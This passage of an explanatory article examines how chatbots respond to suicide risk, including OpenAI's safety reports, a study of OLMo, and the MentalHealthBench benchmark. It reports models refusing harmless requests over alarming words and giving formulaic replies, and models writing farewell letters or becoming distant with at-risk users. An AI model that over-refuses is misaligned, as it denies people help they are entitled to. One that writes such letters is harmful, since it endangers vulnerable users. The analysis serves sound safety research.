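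The previous GPT-5 already had safe-completion training, so the rise from 77% to 91% must have come mainly from something else. The clinicians' examples are a plausible cause, but OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report the effect of each.

The clinicians also disagreed fairly often, reaching the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and these figures would correspond to about 0.42 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on such ratings learns a mixture of professional opinions. The 91% figure measures compliance with OpenAI's own standards, and an individual clinician might approve of more or fewer of the replies.

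### What OpenAI permits and what it measures

In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but should not discuss suicide with teenagers even in creative writing. This supports the explanation that recent models write such stories partly because their developers allow it. His statement doesn't settle what ChatGPT should do when an adult user's main character has the user's own job, family and troubles.

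OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show that progress on self-harm has been uneven. The company simulates long conversations with difficult users and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with company policy. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on the self-harm version of this test than the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real traffic, and that it would investigate the discrepancy.

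How reassuring that is depends on the size of the experiments. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, or 500 in a million. If the old model answered 2% of those badly and the new one 3%, then over a million messages each, the old model would give about ten bad replies and the new one about 15. That difference could easily be chance. Detecting a change like this would require much larger experiments, which OpenAI has enough users to run.

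GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of test. If OpenAI compared it with the August version of Sol, some of this improvement may only have made up for the earlier decline.

OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations that reveal harmful intent only when read as a whole. This is the published OpenAI test most similar to the woman's letter. The company ran it with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines signs of danger from separate conversations, and reports significant gains on every set. It also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer needless caveats, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have come from refusing more of everything.

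OpenAI says these conversations concern self-harm and violence, and doesn't mention stories or farewell notes. A model could improve a lot on the test and still write suicide fiction as readily as before, particularly if the company's policy allows such fiction. Transluce tested models from July 2026 or earlier, so someone would have to run a similar evaluation on Astra to learn whether it handles the letter better.

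OpenAI applies stricter limits for users under 18. When it released the August models, it listed subjects these limits cover, including eating disorders, sexual content, graphic violence and dangerous activities. The list for Astra adds self-harm and emotional reliance, and OpenAI says it trained the model to follow these limits. OpenAI reports better results for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas it tested, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

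### A chatbot that stopped inviting people to talk

A cautious model can also cause harm if it becomes distant. Nick Judd, Alexandre Vaz and colleagues studied this in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, a collaboration between UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, a California school that trains therapists. They tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

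The researchers recruited 43 therapists and trainees, most of whom had treated a suicidal client in the past year. Each played several fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, including hopelessness, a past suicide attempt and past self-injury without suicidal intent. They put each disclosure in their own words and, after every reply, recorded whether the model had named the danger, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking. The sessions took place in July 2025 and produced 829 replies.

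The model showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support in almost every reply. It gave a specific resource, such as a named crisis line, in 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking in only 14%.

The invitations also became rarer as the conversation continued. When the seventh disclosure was about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% (95% interval 0.1% to 3.5%). Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes this as about one-sixth the chance at the first turn. The model therefore rarely invited people to discuss self-injury even at the start, when the chance was about 5%.

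While the model invited less conversation about the danger, it became more likely to name it. Sentio University estimates that the odds of naming it rose by about 62% every two turns. At the first turn, the model named the danger in response to about 27% of disclosures of past suicidal thoughts, and a 62% increase in the odds would raise that probability to about 37%.

The cause of the withdrawal is harder to establish. Every turn added a disclosure, so longer conversations also contained more disclosures. A model that asks fewer questions in any long conversation would have produced the same pattern. The researchers could have checked this with equally long conversations about something ordinary, such as moving house. They also didn't test whether safety training was responsible, though other researchers could, since OLMo's training data and code are public.

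Judd and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They tested one model, with five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven disclosures. The therapists who wrote the messages may be quite unlike the people who confide in chatbots, and only one person rated each reply. The seven risk factors, taken from Franklin and colleagues' review, are weak predictors of suicide. The study therefore measures whether the model follows clinical guidance on difficult disclosures, not how it responds to people who are about to attempt suicide.

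Withdrawal isn't only a fault of older open models. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT asked teenagers far fewer questions after its August 2026 changes. Some newer models may not have the problem, though. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models in conversations of up to 20 turns, found that current models can perform very well when the risk emerges gradually.

The five things the therapists recorded also don't include whether the model fulfilled the request, so a model could do all five, then write the farewell letter, and still get full marks.

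### Writers, mourners and people who need to talk

The main objection to restricting this kind of help is that a broad rule would mostly affect people who aren't in danger, such as novelists and mourners. XSTest showed models refusing harmless questions because of a single alarming word.

Defenders of restrictions can reply that the model should use context. In the earlier invented example of a million users, refusing a letter only when the user had also mentioned having no future would cut the number of people wrongly refused from nearly 10,000 to about 100. That answers most of the objection, but only 90 of the 300 people at risk who asked for a letter had mentioned this, so the other 210 would still get their letters.

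Asking what the letter is for could help with some of those 210. Anyone helping with a letter would want to know this, so the question wouldn't seem like an accusation, and the answer would improve the letter. Some people at risk would lie, but others might say something that gives the model a reason to ask more. The model could then ask directly about suicide only when users have given some sign of danger, and hold off on writing the letter only when the signs are fairly strong.

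Context can also narrow the restriction on fiction. A model can write about a character's death without describing a method or presenting the death as a solution, the two features that most resemble harmful news coverage. Few novels need to describe the method in detail. If the character closely resembles the user, the model can point this out, ask about it, and continue with the book if the answer is reassuring.

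The objection is strongest for people who are suicidal and want to talk. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis may itself be harmful when the chatbot has a chance to help. A helpline number doesn't fully make up for this, because some people are afraid to call. Crisis lines sometimes call the police when they think someone is in imminent danger, which can be especially risky for people in minority groups who are more likely to face police violence.

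A reply that keeps the conversation open can still feel like a dismissal if the model gives it to everybody. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, found that the models relied on formulaic and inauthentic default replies. A user who has already received the same reply twice may well stop reading it after the first few words.

Some researchers now measure refusal itself as a safety problem. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) compares 20 models on 610 mental health conversations that clinicians selected from HealthBench, OpenAI's general health test. The best models were statistically tied on overall quality, so their refusal behaviour may distinguish them better.

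A developer who counts every refusal as a success will therefore miss some of the harm. A model still doesn't have to write the farewell letter. The woman may need to keep talking, but she can do that without the letter.

### MentalHealthBench

OpenAI published its own test, MentalHealthBench, on 23 September 2026, about three weeks after Transluce's evaluation. OpenAI says in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most earlier tests focused on emergencies and judged replies by broad, predefined criteria. The new benchmark also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it.

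DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an AI-written brief on a Chinese technology site, describes 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. They range from non-urgent to emergency, and the users include teenagers, adults and carers. The experts, from 22 countries, wrote 5,262 weighted criteria for grading the replies, a little over four per conversation.

The benchmark would test how a model handles indirect requests only in conversations where the user shows some sign of risk and then asks for an ordinary task, and where the criteria penalise the model for simply doing it. A benchmark covering the full range of mental health conversations might contain many such cases or hardly any.

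Even if the evaluation includes conversations involving a possible farewell letter, a total score could hide a model's failure on them. If 20 of the 1,215 conversations were of this kind, a model that got zero on all 20 would lose at most 1.6 percentage points overall, less than the gap between many pairs of models.

A reply that supports the user but also does something it shouldn't can still score fairly well. For example, the woman's request might have four equally weighted criteria: the model should recognise her distress, express concern, suggest a source of help and hold off on the letter. A reply that met the first three but wrote the letter would score 75%. The experts could prevent this by giving the last criterion much more weight or by subtracting points for writing the letter.

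Longer replies may also score higher. OpenAI acknowledges that HealthBench can reward length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion, and it now adjusts scores for length. On a test of mental health conversations, an unadjusted score could favour a model that surrounds the letter with several paragraphs of support.

By October 2026, OpenAI had begun to include the benchmark in its safety reports, such as *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). An overall score would be weak evidence of how a model responds to requests for farewell letters. But the benchmark is open, so outsiders can look for conversations that contain indirect requests and report those results separately.

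### How the developers responded to Transluce

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave Axios statements about Transluce's evaluation. OpenAI said the report showed "encouraging progress" by its own models and those of other companies, and that it had more work under way. Anthropic said such reports help it see where its safeguards work and where they could improve. Megan Jones Bell, a senior director at Google, said Gemini continues to improve and that the company applies the same research-backed approach to AI it has long used to help people find crisis support.

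In these statements, the companies didn't dispute the findings, whereas OpenAI did dispute the criticism of its teen settings. They also didn't mention fiction or farewell notes, or say whether they intend to change how their models handle them. The companies had little reason to go into detail, because the overall results made them look good.

Anthropic pointed to its expert-informed training and to classifiers that recognise signs of crisis and show users support in real time. Unlike training, the classifiers don't change the story or letter the model writes, because they only add a banner.

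Schwettmann told Axios that there will always be failures, and that the solution is to anticipate them instead of trying to build a perfect model. Transluce's published transcripts give developers many such failures to learn from. But if developers train on those transcripts, their next models could do better with Transluce's 157 simulated users than with real people, and Transluce would need new simulated users to find out.
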